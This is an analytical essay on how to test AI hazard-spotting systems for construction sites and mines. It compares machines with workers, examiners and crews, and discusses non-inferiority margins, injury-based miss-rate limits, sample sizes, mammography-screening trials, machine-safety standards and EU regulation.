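Without help, the models that Chaudhary and colleagues tested found fewer hazards than the average construction worker. But few sites depend on one worker looking at a photograph, so beating that worker would not show that a machine makes a site safer. A manager has to choose between running the site with the machine and without it, so the best comparison is with whatever the machine would change. If it would replace an inspection, the developers should compare it with that inspection. If it would advise a worker, they should measure what the worker finds with the advice.

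### Individual workers and experts

The average worker is often the person in danger, and may also be the one using an assistant on a phone. Researchers can recruit ordinary workers in large numbers, as they did for the 16 photographs, so the averages are fairly precise. That makes the average worker a good starting point for judging a tool meant to help workers, but a poor standard for one that would take over an examiner's round, because nobody currently relies on the average worker to do that job.

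Safety professionals had the highest average of any group in the NIOSH mine study. They are also the people a company would otherwise pay to review site photographs at head office. For software that only reviews such photographs, testing safety professionals on photographs comes close to the real comparison, because both would work from the same pictures.

The best individual's score suggests what a person can achieve under the test's conditions. In the mine study it was 78%, and an employer might want a machine to match that before trusting it with lethal hazards. But a top score is partly luck. If 12 professionals all had a true hit rate of 61%, the best of them would probably still score nearly 70% on a test with 101 hazards. Retesting the top scorer on new scenes would remove most of the luck, but a site still can't have its best person on every shift.

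### The "competent person"

US mining law requires a "competent person" to examine workplaces. The federal regulations (eCFR) define this as a person with "abilities and experience that fully qualify him to perform the duty". Neither this definition nor OSHA's definition for construction includes a hit rate or a test.

The mine operator decides who qualifies as a competent person to examine workplaces. According to the US Mine Safety and Health Administration's (MSHA) *Master FAQs*, that person should be able to recognise hazards that someone familiar with mining could predict, and training in how to carry out examinations would be an "appropriate part" of preparing for the role. MSHA did not require extra training when it revised its examination rule in 2017, according to *MSHA Issues Final Workplace Examination Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Kelly.

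Hrica and Eiter note that the official guidance does not explain what knowledge, skills or experience make someone a good examiner. The safety professionals they interviewed emphasized knowing the site. One said it took about a year to learn how the system at one site should run. Another recalled a fatal collapse of a storage bin and said an examiner would have needed to know that ordinary bolts cannot hold 100 tons over time.

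This kind of knowledge is the best reason to compare a machine with the examiner it would replace. A model might beat ten examiners from other quarries on a set of photographs and still do worse than the one who knows this bin. Without a performance test, one mine's examiner may also find far more hazards than another's even though both are legally competent, so a claim that a machine is "as good as a competent person" means little until somebody has tested the examiners it is compared with. Developers should recruit examiners from the mines that would use the system, but should not be free to choose which examiners take part.

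### Five pairs of eyes

Several people often work near the same hazard, and it may be enough for one of them to notice it and warn the others. If each of n people has the same chance p of finding a hazard, and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is one person's chance of missing the hazard, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that everyone misses it. Workers found about 60% of the gravity hazards in the 16 photographs and about 8% of the chemical ones. For a crew of five, the formula gives:

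- gravity hazards: 1 − 0.40⁵ = 99%
- chemical hazards: 1 − 0.92⁵ = 34%

A model that found 85% of the gravity hazards would find far more than the average worker but fewer than the five workers together. If a developer reported only the comparison with the average worker, the model would look better than the protection a crew already has.

The formula overestimates crews' performance, however, because people tend to miss the same hazards. Workers found 43% of the temperature hazards on average, which gives 94% for a crew of five under the formula. But the hit rates for individual temperature hazards had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. If 83% of workers recognised half of the hazards and 3% recognised the other half, the average and spread would be the same, but a crew of five would find almost all of the first half and only 14% of the second, or 57% overall.

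Any such variation lowers the crew's result, because extra people add little when nearly everyone sees a hazard or when nearly nobody can. The reduction can be large for hazards that workers rarely report. If 80% of workers recognised one chemical hazard in ten and nobody recognised the other nine, the average would still be 8%, but a crew of five would find only 10% of the hazards, compared with 34% if each worker independently had an 8% chance of recognising each one.

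People on a crew have often had the same induction and the same foreman, so they have similar blind spots. Someone who notices a hazard may also keep quiet because he assumes the others have seen it. The crews that planned their work together in the Construction Industry Institute's trials averaged 45%, far below 99%, although the trials did not test the formula directly. A crew of mixed trades might do better if the electrician and the welder miss different things.

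False alarms also accumulate across a crew. If each of five workers raised one on 10% of safe scenes, independently of the others, at least one worker would do so on 41% of them. Researchers should have real crews search the scenes together and hand in one list, then count both missed hazards and false alarms, rather than calculate a crew's score from individual scores.

### The whole inspection

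An inspection involves more than finding hazards. MSHA's *Examinations of Working Places in Metal and Nonmetal Mines* summarises a rule that has been in force since September 2019. The mine operator must promptly start to correct what the examiner finds, and must warn miners about any uncorrected hazard before they are exposed to it. If there is imminent danger, the operator must withdraw everyone from the area. The operator must also record each hazardous condition and the date it was corrected.

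The regulator's reasons for the rule suggest that these later steps matter. *Examinations of Working Places in Metal and Nonmetal Mines* (Federal Register, 2017) describes the regulator's review of 110 fatal accidents, in which 122 miners died. Sixteen of the accidents, with 18 deaths, led to citations for serious conditions that the operator should have known about. The regulator believes that a written record might have prompted operators to fix these conditions in time. Although made in hindsight, this judgement is a good reason to count the hazards that a mine corrects as well as those that someone notices. Software that found more hazards than the examiner would be no improvement if nobody read its reports.

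Comparing whole procedures can also favour the machine. A camera could catch a rockfall an hour after the examiner has gone, but a comparison limited to the examiner's round would not count that detection, so researchers should compare the two over the whole shift.

### A worker with a machine

Most products advise people, so the obvious comparison is between workers who have the advice and similar workers who do not. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that even a mediocre AI can be valuable in this role. If a person finds 80% of hazards, an AI finds 70%, and their misses are independent, together they will miss 6% (0.20 × 0.30).

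This is the crew formula again, with the same assumption that misses are unrelated. With the same two hit rates, both could miss anywhere from zero to 20% of hazards, depending on how much their misses overlap. Radpour accepts that related errors are the most dangerous case but expects few of them when AI acts as an adviser, since software does not get tired or distracted. This is reasonable for lapses of attention but less convincing for gaps in knowledge, because the models that Chaudhary and colleagues tested did badly on pressure and radiation hazards, which workers also rarely report.

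Advice can also change how people search. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on safety engineering, Siddique (2026) argues that engineers who read an AI's analysis first tend to adopt its categories and spend their time checking its findings instead of looking for other hazards. They may also doubt any hazard the AI did not list. Siddique guesses that 60% to 70% of their effort goes into checking, but has not measured it. If the argument is right, a site would do better to have the worker and the AI search separately and then combine their lists, or to have the worker search first and then ask the AI what is missing. Researchers could easily test this by giving the same tool to some groups before they search and to others afterwards.

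Experiments with students suggest that AI advice helps people find hazards. Chaudhary and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which 42 construction engineering students used ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that it was particularly effective as an aid to hazard recognition, but advised caution in using it to teach safety. *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT* (Uddin, Albert and Tamanna, 2024) reports an experiment in which 162 students looked for hazards at the design stage of a project, with or without ChatGPT. Chaudhary and colleagues put the improvement at about 40%. If that is a relative gain, a student who would have found 30% of the hazards without ChatGPT would find 42% with it. If it means 40 percentage points, the student would find 70%.

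Models working alone on photographs did much worse than one might expect from these results. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that people used their own reasoning to fill the gaps in the AI's answers. The earlier experiments also used only text, so the students had to look for hazards themselves while ChatGPT supplied reminders. A reminder about reversing vehicles helps someone who can see the excavator, even if ChatGPT cannot. Experienced workers have not yet been shown to gain as much as students.

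Experiments of this kind need a control group that gets a second look without the AI, because people who search a scene twice will probably find more the second time even without help.

### Too much trust, and too little

There is little direct evidence that workers rely too heavily on hazard-spotting AI. In a survey of construction professionals, Farooqui, Hassan and colleagues report early signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, but a survey can't show how many hazards anyone missed as a result. Siddique cites stronger evidence from another kind of work, a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks the AI was not good at.

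People can also rely too little on good advice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment outside safety work, every worker improved with recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time. But only 25% of the workers were more accurate than the AI alone, and this fell to 19% when a human resources specialist could see how much they relied on it. A test of assisted workers should therefore also measure the machine alone. Otherwise a developer could report that the machine helped its users without disclosing that most of them would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

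Changing the reward for a right answer may reduce people's over-reliance on AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested this in an image-classification experiment with 180 people. Incentives that adapted during the task reduced over-reliance and improved the joint results of people and AI, while fixed incentives encouraged people to game the system. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes regular drills to detect over-reliance. On a building site, a supervisor might insert a false "all clear" into an AI assistant's answers and see whether the worker objects. The paper warns that drills can create risks, so the supervisor would need to make sure nobody acted on the false answer.

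Live alarms have a different weakness, which is that workers can start to ignore them. *Road Construction Workers’ Boredom Susceptibility, Habituation to Warning Alarms, and Accident Proneness* (Kim, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which road workers swept debris in a virtual work zone while a street sweeper repeatedly drove up behind them. An alarm sounded at each approach. All the workers had taken OSHA safety courses, and the researchers had told them to pay attention to the alarms. After at least ten approaches, the virtual sweeper ran over anyone who had ignored more than three of the last five alarms. This happened to 21 of the 33 workers who finished, within 20 minutes of starting.

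Every one of those alarms was accurate, because a vehicle really was approaching. But the vehicle always stopped 7.5 metres away and backed off, and workers who had the virtual accident said they had come to think it would not hurt them. High precision may therefore not be enough to keep people heeding alarms. Kim told ASME's *Immersive Tech on the Alert* that workers still hear repeated alarms but give them less attention. The experiment packed many approaches into a few minutes, so workers on a real road might take longer to stop checking.

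Alarms that people do heed can reduce how much work they get done. Chang (2025) tested an AI assistant that warned 105 construction students of approaching drones as they laid bricks. With the assistant, they noticed drones after 7.3 seconds on average, compared with 13.3 seconds without it, but they laid 28% fewer bricks. Some students still did not look at the drone after the warning, most often when it was only inspecting their work and they did not need to deal with it. Measuring only whether the assistant detected drones would not have revealed any of these effects.

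### Should people and machines take the test together?

Some AI researchers want joint testing to become much more common. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, call for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that such evaluations are more realistic than testing AI alone, and that they encourage developers to build tools that help people instead of replacing them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a similar case. They cite evidence that improving an AI's accuracy when it works alone can make the people using it perform worse, because its errors become harder for them to predict.

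Joint tests are slow and expensive, and the results depend on who takes part. Kulveit and colleagues would reserve them for systems close to deployment. Developers would first test the AI alone, then with software that imitates a human user. But the researchers accept that simulated users probably show too little fatigue and bias. A joint test of hazard recognition needs to capture both, so simulated workers would be a poor substitute for real ones.

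The main objection to judging a machine by its joint result with workers is that the result can be good even if the machine finds few hazards itself. Suppose workers find 60% of hazards alone and 75% with a machine's help. If they search as carefully as before and accept all its correct reports, the machine must have found the extra 15%. It may also have found all, some or none of the workers' 60%, so its own hit rate could be anywhere between 15% and 75%. If the workers later stopped searching and relied on the machine, the site's hit rate would be the machine's own, which could be as low as 15%.

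Kulveit and colleagues want to keep standalone tests, and they agree that a self-driving car needs them. So does any machine that can act before a person intervenes. Developers also update models often, and rerunning a standalone test on each new version is much easier than recruiting another group of miners. A hazard-spotting system therefore needs both tests, with its own misses and false alarms published next to those of the people who use it.

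### A camera, a phone and a robot

The choice of comparison group follows fairly directly from the way a site plans to use the system:

| System | What it changes | Compare with | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that warns people near an excavator | Adds alarms to the work of a crew and a spotter | The same crew and spotter without the camera | How often and how long people stay in the excavator's path |
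| Phone assistant that comments on a worker's photographs | The worker's own search | Similar workers with the same time but no assistant | Hazards and false alarms on the worker's final list |
| Robot that takes over the pre-shift round | The examiner's round | The mine's own examiners on the same rounds | Hazards that the mine corrects before anyone is exposed |

If the site dismisses the spotter once the camera is running, the camera and crew must match what the crew and spotter achieved together. The test must also cover the whole area around the excavator, including the parts the camera can't see. A hazard hidden behind a stack of pipes counts as a miss for the camera, even if no software could have found it in the picture. *Five Reasons Why Total Reliance on Video-Based AI for Construction Jobsite Safety*, an opinion article in Construction Executive, points out that site cameras are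 often far from the work and that their angles change regularly.

With the phone, the worker decides what to photograph. He may never point it at a hazard he hasn't noticed, so a test that uses ready-made pictures would exaggerate the benefit. The phone's use can also change. A mine operator might decide that a newcomer with a phone assistant is now competent to do the examinations. The newcomer with the phone should then match an experienced examiner without one, which is much harder than outperforming a newcomer without a phone.

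The rule works well for the robot as long as it only inspects, but it is harder to apply to a driverless excavator. The natural comparison is with a human operator and any spotter, but the excavator could also create new hazards, such as stopping suddenly because of a shadow, and researchers would have to count these too. Testing the excavator together with workers can't replace testing it on its own, because the labourer behind it may have no time to correct its mistake.

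### A trial against existing practice

The Swedish breast-cancer screening trial MASAI is a good example of a comparison with the procedure already in use. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

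The final results, by Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, are based mainly on interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
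| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate for cancer | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided before the analysis to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the AI procedure passed. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%" overstates the result, because the confidence interval includes no change and a modest increase. The higher hit rate was statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

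The trial tested a new way of dividing the work between people and software, with at least one radiologist still reading each mammogram. It did not show that AI can read mammograms as well as a radiologist. A hospital deciding whether to change its procedure needs to know how the new arrangement performs. A site deciding whether to let software choose which areas get a second inspection could use the same trial design.

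Workplaces would be harder to study. A cancer that screening misses often shows up within a couple of years. Most missed hazards hurt nobody, and many disappear by the end of the shift, so researchers could not find them by waiting for injuries. Even in screening, there were only about 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women. Researchers would also have to randomize whole sites or shifts, because a camera covers everyone on a site, which would leave far fewer units to compare than the Swedish trial had.

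The tasks also differ. Radiologists look for one disease in standardised images, and reading them is their job. A labourer has to notice many kinds of danger while doing other work, and may ignore the machine's warning or hear it too late. The Swedish researchers also had a well-defined procedure to compare the AI with. In a mine, the equivalent is an examination by whoever the operator considers competent, so researchers would first have to find out how good those examinations are.

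## What miss rate is acceptable, and what test could show it?

Suppose a machine finds 85% of the hazards in a fair test. It outperforms the mine safety professionals in the NIOSH laboratory, who found 61%, but falls short of the 90% that some mining researchers treat as mastery. That rate might be adequate for finding loose cables but far too low for detecting people behind an excavator. A buyer could require a machine to be no worse than people, to reach a fixed level, or to keep the expected number of injuries tolerably low, and the choice could determine whether this machine passes. The buyer also needs a test that can show whether the machine meets the requirement.

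### Where the 90% level comes from

The 90% level goes back to a US Bureau of Mines report, *Effective Hazard Recognition Training Using a Latent-Image, Three-Dimensional Slide Simulation Exercise*, by Barrett and Kowalski (1995, though some later papers date it to 1994). In the exercise, coal miners looked at 3-D slides of dangerous roofs and answered questions about them. For critical skills such as hazard recognition, Barrett and Kowalski called a rate of at least 90% "a reasonable standard for mastery", because a lower rate can have severe consequences. They gave no data for the number and cited no source.

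Only one of the 11 miners in the two experiments reached 90%. In one experiment, six miners returning from a three-year layoff walked through a real mine and had a minute at each of 12 stations to write down what was wrong with the roof and walls. The three who had done the exercise averaged 82%, and the three who had not averaged 53%. In the other experiment, five working miners averaged 35% before the exercise and 51% on the same route afterwards.

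Even that score measured more than the hit rate. Of the 20 points available, 18 were for finding hazards and two were for correctly reporting that a station had none. A miner who found all 18 hazards but raised a false alarm at both safe stations would also have scored 90%.

The 90% standard later came to sound better supported than it was. In their 2018 paper on the mine panoramas, Eiter and colleagues wrote that researchers had previously used 90% as the standard for mastery. A year later, in the paper on training software, Eiter and colleagues called it "previously established".

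Finding 90% of hazards is a reasonable goal for a training course, since trainers can use it to identify who needs more practice. It is harder to defend as a limit for a machine, because nobody derived it from injury data and it allows one miss in ten whether the hazard is a trailing cable or an unstable roof.

A test against any fixed level also has to allow for chance. Orooje and colleagues' system with a reference library found just under 90% of 421 hazards. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 92%, so the result cannot show whether its true hit rate is above or below 90%. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a stricter rule for medical software, which passes only if the lower confidence limit of its score clears a target set in advance. Some of its test groups had only 60 cases, and at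 95% confidence even a perfect score on that many gives a lower limit of about 96%.

### No worse than people

Researchers use a non-inferiority test to show that something new is not much worse than what it would replace. They first choose a margin, which is the largest shortfall they will accept. They then measure both hit rates and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. The machine passes only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin:

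lower confidence limit of (machine hit rate − human hit rate) > −margin

Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), this rule limits the risk of a false pass to 2.5%.

Finding no significant difference is much weaker evidence that a machine performs as well as an examiner. Suppose an examiner finds 12 of 20 hazards and a machine finds 9 of another 20. The 95% interval for the machine's detection rate minus the examiner's runs from about −46 to +16 percentage points. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not significant, but the machine could easily be far worse. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, warns against reading such an interval as evidence that two methods are alike.

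A non-inferiority test avoids that mistake, but it can still let a poor machine through. Suppose people score 61% and the margin is ten points. If people and the machine each get a separate set of hazards, and every answer is independent, these are the lowest machine scores that pass:

| Hazards in each set | Lowest passing score | Share of hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55.4% | 44.6% |
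| 10,000 | 52.4% | 47.6% |

The smallest test gives such an uncertain result that the machine has to outscore people to pass. In the largest, it can pass while missing almost half of the hazards. The large test measures the shortfall precisely, so the problem is with the baseline and the margin.

A ten-point margin also allows a larger relative increase in missed hazards when the baseline is higher. It lets misses rise by about a quarter from a baseline of 61%, from 39 to 49 in every 100, but triple from a baseline of 95%, from 5 to 15. Setting the margin as a ratio avoids this. The Swedish breast-screening trial accepted at most 20% more interval cancers, and the same rule for hazards would let a 5% miss rate rise only to 6%.

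Medical trials use a wide range of margins. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) lists three large ones: 3.5 percentage points for recurrent blood clots or death, 8 points in a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia, and 12 points for suppressing HIV. Hazard recognition has no customary margin, so the organisers have to justify their own.

The size of the test is a poor reason for choosing a margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* bases its two-point accuracy margin on how finely its test could measure, which is reasonable for comparing software when little depends on the difference. In drug trials, the European Medicines Agency warns against picking an "arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of feasible size could not rule out a difference that matters. A quarry that can test only 100 hazards should likewise admit that its test is too small to support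 the claim it wants to make.

The agency also does not let a new treatment's expected benefits elsewhere justify a wider margin at the planning stage. Likewise, it would be better to measure how many hazards a camera finds at night and report that separately than to allow its vendor a wider margin because the camera works all night.

If a developer compares each software update only with the previous version, a ten-point margin could let the hit rate fall from 61% to 51%, then 41%, then 31% in three updates. Developers should compare each new version with the original human baseline.

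*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this kind of test. The study used past mammograms from 45,602 women to compare the usual two human readers with one human reader and an AI. Pairs of readers settled the cases that needed arbitration. The hit rate was 48.0% with two people and 49.2% with one person and the AI. The difference of 1.2 percentage points had a lower confidence limit of −0.7, well above the −5 that the test required. The AI arrangement also passed the test for correctly clearing healthy women, so its hits did not come with more false alarms.

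Both hit rates were below 50% because the researchers counted cancers that doctors found up to 39 months after screening, many of which nobody could have seen at the time. The AI arrangement caught 92.3% of the cancers that the original screening had found. But the non-inferiority test only compares the two hit rates, so it can't show whether either is good enough. The AI arrangement would still have passed if both rates had been low because of carelessness.

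A badly run test makes a false pass more likely, as the European Medicines Agency points out. Suppose an examiner finds 90% of hazards in clear photographs and a machine finds 80%. If half of the test photographs are so dark that both find only 30%, the averages become 60% and 55%. The gap shrinks from ten points to five, so the machine could pass if the margin is six points. Tired volunteers and errors in the answer key can also shrink the gap. In drug trials, a placebo group can show whether the trial can detect a difference. A hazard test could similarly include a group that should do worse than the examiners, such as newcomers or an outdated model. If the test cannot distinguish that group from the examiners, a pass is weak evidence that the machine performs acceptably.

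### Counting injuries

The third approach starts from the harm that a miss could cause. Call it an encounter whenever someone comes close enough to a hazard to be hurt if nothing intervenes. If a miss leaves the person relying on other safeguards, then:

expected injuries = encounters × miss rate × chance that other safeguards fail × chance of injury

Suppose a site has 10,000 encounters with reversing vehicles in a year. When the machine misses one, the spotter, the driver and the worker's own hearing all fail one time in ten. When they fail too, the worker is hurt one time in 100. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

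- at a 40% miss rate, 10,000 × 0.40 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 4 injuries
- at a 10% miss rate, 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 injury

This also gives a way to choose a non-inferiority margin. At this site, each increase of ten percentage points in the miss rate means one more injury a year. If the managers would accept no more than one extra injury in five years, the margin is two percentage points.

The other safeguards can matter more than the machine. Suppose the site buys the machine with the 10% miss rate but dismisses the spotter, and the remaining safeguards then fail half the time. The expected number of injuries rises to five, which is more than with the worse machine and the spotter.

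Multiplying the two failure rates also assumes that the machine and the other safeguards fail independently, but dust can blind the camera and the spotter at once. Suppose one encounter in ten happens in thick dust, when the machine misses 55% of hazards and the other safeguards fail 55% of the time. In clear air, both figures are 5%. Each failure rate still averages 10%, but the machine and the other safeguards now fail together in 3.25% of encounters instead of 1%, so the site should expect about three injuries instead of one.

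Workers may also ignore correct alarms, as many did in the street-sweeper experiment. If they ignore one in five, a machine with a 10% miss rate leaves them unprotected in 28% of encounters, and the expected injuries rise from one to 2.8.

*The concept of degraded images applied to hazard recognition training in mining* (Kowalski-Trakofler and Barrett, 2003) offers some evidence that better hazard recognition prevents injuries. Lost-time injuries fell at mines in Alabama and Illinois soon after miners there trained with realistic, poorly lit pictures of hazards. The decline may have had other causes, such as a change in staffing or production, so it would be unwise to use it to calculate how many injuries each extra point on a test prevents.

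Few sites have their own numbers for this calculation. They can count encounters from video or from radio tags on workers and vehicles, and near misses give some idea of how often the other safeguards fail. The chance of injury is the hardest to estimate because injuries are rare, so managers should try a range of values. If a plausible change in one value makes an acceptable result unacceptable, they need better data or another safeguard.

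### Separate limits for fatal and minor hazards

The calculation can be turned round to give the highest acceptable miss rate, by dividing the harm a site will tolerate by the harm it would expect if the machine missed everything. The answer differs greatly between hazards, as another invented case shows:

| | Person behind a reversing vehicle | Loose cable on a walkway |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters a year | 10,000 | 50,000 |
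| Chance that other safeguards fail | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of harm if they do | 0.001 (death) | 0.001 (minor injury) |
| Harm if the machine missed everything | 1 death a year | 25 minor injuries a year |
| Harm the site will tolerate | 1 death in 100 years | 5 minor injuries a year |
| Highest acceptable miss rate | 1% | 20% |

If the machine that finds 85% of hazards does equally well on both types, its 15% miss rate is acceptable for the cables but 15 times too high for people behind vehicles. A single pass mark of 90% would be stricter than necessary for the cables and would still allow ten times too many misses of people behind vehicles.

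How much risk to tolerate is a moral and political question as well as a technical one. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 as a rough upper limit for workers, and expects employers to go well below it where they reasonably can. On a site with 100 workers, that limit would mean one death every ten years from all causes. One death every 100 years from reversing vehicles would be a tenth of that. The workers who bear the risk should have a say in the figure and see it before the test.

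The machine has to meet each limit separately. If it meets only the one for cables, the site can use it for cables and leave the vehicles to the spotter.

### How much a test can prove

A machine that misses nothing in a test may still miss hazards at work. If its true miss rate is p, and the hazards are independent, its chance of finding all n hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%, and it works out at about 3/n. A perfect score on all 101 hazards in the mine panoramas would therefore show only that the miss rate is below about 3%. Each miss raises the number of hazards needed:

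| Misses in the test | Hazards needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Hazards needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

The organisers have to fix the number of hazards in advance, because a developer who keeps adding hazards until the result looks good enough has much more than a 5% chance of a false pass.

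A machine also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. One with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of finding all 300 hazards, while one with a miss rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance.

Setting a separate miss-rate limit for each type of hazard requires a separate sample of each type. Only five of the 101 hazards in the panoramas were falling, rolling or sliding rock, a class of accident that killed 22 US miners in the years that Eiter and colleagues studied. Finding all five would still leave an upper limit of 45% on the miss rate. Even very large studies have too few cases in some subgroups. The study by Warren and colleagues included 723 cancers, but 25 of its 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300. Among women whose mammograms came from one maker's machines, the AI arrangement's hit rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than that of two human readers. That group had only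 35 cancers, and the interval for the difference ran from −14.3 to zero, so the study could not rule out a serious shortfall on those machines.

The count of 300 also assumes that each hazard is a fresh trial. Three hundred frames from one video of a reversing excavator are closer to a single trial, because a model that recognises the danger in one frame will probably recognise it in the next. Ten hazards in one photograph share the same light, camera and weather. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

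effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of hazards in each photograph, and r is the correlation between the results for two hazards in the same photograph, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With 300 hazards in 30 photographs and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of hazards is 107. A perfect score would then show that the miss rate is below about 3%, rather than below 1%.

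The 49 participants in the NIOSH study gave nearly 5,000 answers about the 101 hazards, but these were not independent results, because answers from the same person are related. Twelve of the participants were safety professionals. If the true hit rates of such professionals have a standard deviation of eight points, an average from 12 of them is uncertain by about five points either way, however many hazards each person searches for. A test would need more than those 12 to show that a machine is within two points of safety professionals in general.

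Analysts can deal with much of this by treating a whole photograph, person or site as the unit. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports results for 115,973 cases and 231,268 breasts, but counting breasts does not provide twice as much independent evidence. For the breast-level results, the study used bootstrap tests, which repeatedly redraw the sample to see how much the result varies. Tests for hazards should redraw whole sites. But *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), on testing security software, cautions that resampling whole projects "is not a cure for very few clusters", so even a thousand photographs from two quarries would provide little evidence about a third.

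Testing people and the machine on the same scenes makes the comparison more precise. Suppose each finds 610 of 1,000 hazards. If they search separate sets of hazards, the difference between their miss rates is uncertain by about 4.3 percentage points either way. If they search the same set, and there are 200 hazards that one finds and the other misses, the uncertainty falls to 2.8 points.

### What machine-safety standards measure

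Engineers already have numerical targets for safety equipment, but these may not suit a model. The best known come from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. ISO 21448, written for road vehicles, covers systems that can misread a scene even when nothing is broken.

| Standard | What can go wrong | Numerical target |
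|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | A safety system fails, for example because a relay sticks | Four levels, from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour for systems in frequent use |
| ISO 13849 | A part of a machine's safety controls fails | Five levels, from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour |
| ISO 21448 | A vehicle's sensors or software misjudge a situation although they work as designed | None; developers set and justify their own |

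For systems that rarely have to act, IEC 61508 also gives a probability of failure on demand. At the standard's lowest level, the system may fail between one time in 100 and one time in ten. This closely resembles a miss rate, so a vendor could claim that a machine that misses 5% of hazards meets the level.

The claim would be wrong because the number covers random hardware failures, which engineers can estimate from records of many identical parts that wear out in similar conditions. IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 instead address design and software mistakes through requirements for how engineers specify, write and check the system. A model that cannot recognise a crouching worker has no worn part to replace, and it will fail again whenever the same scene recurs. A second camera with the same model protects against a broken camera, but both copies are likely to miss the same worker.

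ISO 13849's second-highest level requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If people walk behind an excavator ten times an hour and the model misses 1% of them, it misses someone about every ten hours, which is 100,000 times that limit. A camera system's electronics could meet this level even if its model misses people far more often. A buyer who sees the level on a data sheet should ask whether it covers the model's detection errors or only failures of the equipment that runs it.

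ISO 21448 is a much better fit for a model that misreads a scene. It divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers test the known hazardous situations and look for unknown ones by trying the system in varied and unusual conditions. For an excavator, a worker half hidden by a pile of pipes might be a known hazard, while a worker carrying a sheet of reflective insulation might be an unknown one.

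Machine makers could use this method, but they would have to supply their own evidence. Roads have lanes, signs and traffic rules, whereas a building site can change its layout overnight. Software that inspects scaffolding also has no obvious equivalent to miles driven without an accident.

### What the law requires

None of the main EU and US rules for machinery, AI and workplace safety sets a maximum miss rate for recognising hazards. In the European Union, the requirements are also changing. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the EU's AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed several duties and moved others:

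| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The old Machinery Directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| From 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, which include some monitoring of workers |
| By 2 August 2028 | New requirements for high-risk AI, added to the Machinery Regulation |

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by a French occupational-risk body, includes a vision system that detects people near a machine among its examples. Makers of such a system will mostly have to follow the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act. Under the Omnibus (full text on EUR-Lex), a part is a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people. A camera that stops an excavator clearly qualifies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary,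 notes that AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger someone.

Some machine-learning components will need approval from an independent body. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists those that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function. It is debatable whether this includes a model that stops learning before it is sold.

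The European Commission still has to write the detailed AI requirements for machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the instruction that these requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. One rule requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the maker must declare in the instructions for use. Buyers should therefore eventually get a figure, but the maker will choose the measure. An accuracy figure can mean little without a hit rate, as with the 95% that DroneDeploy advertises.

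Software that only sends reports to a manager is probably not part of a machine. It could still come under the AI Act if it monitors and evaluates individual workers' behaviour, for example by recording who was not wearing a helmet. Systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that replaces the underlying model every few months might lose that exemption.

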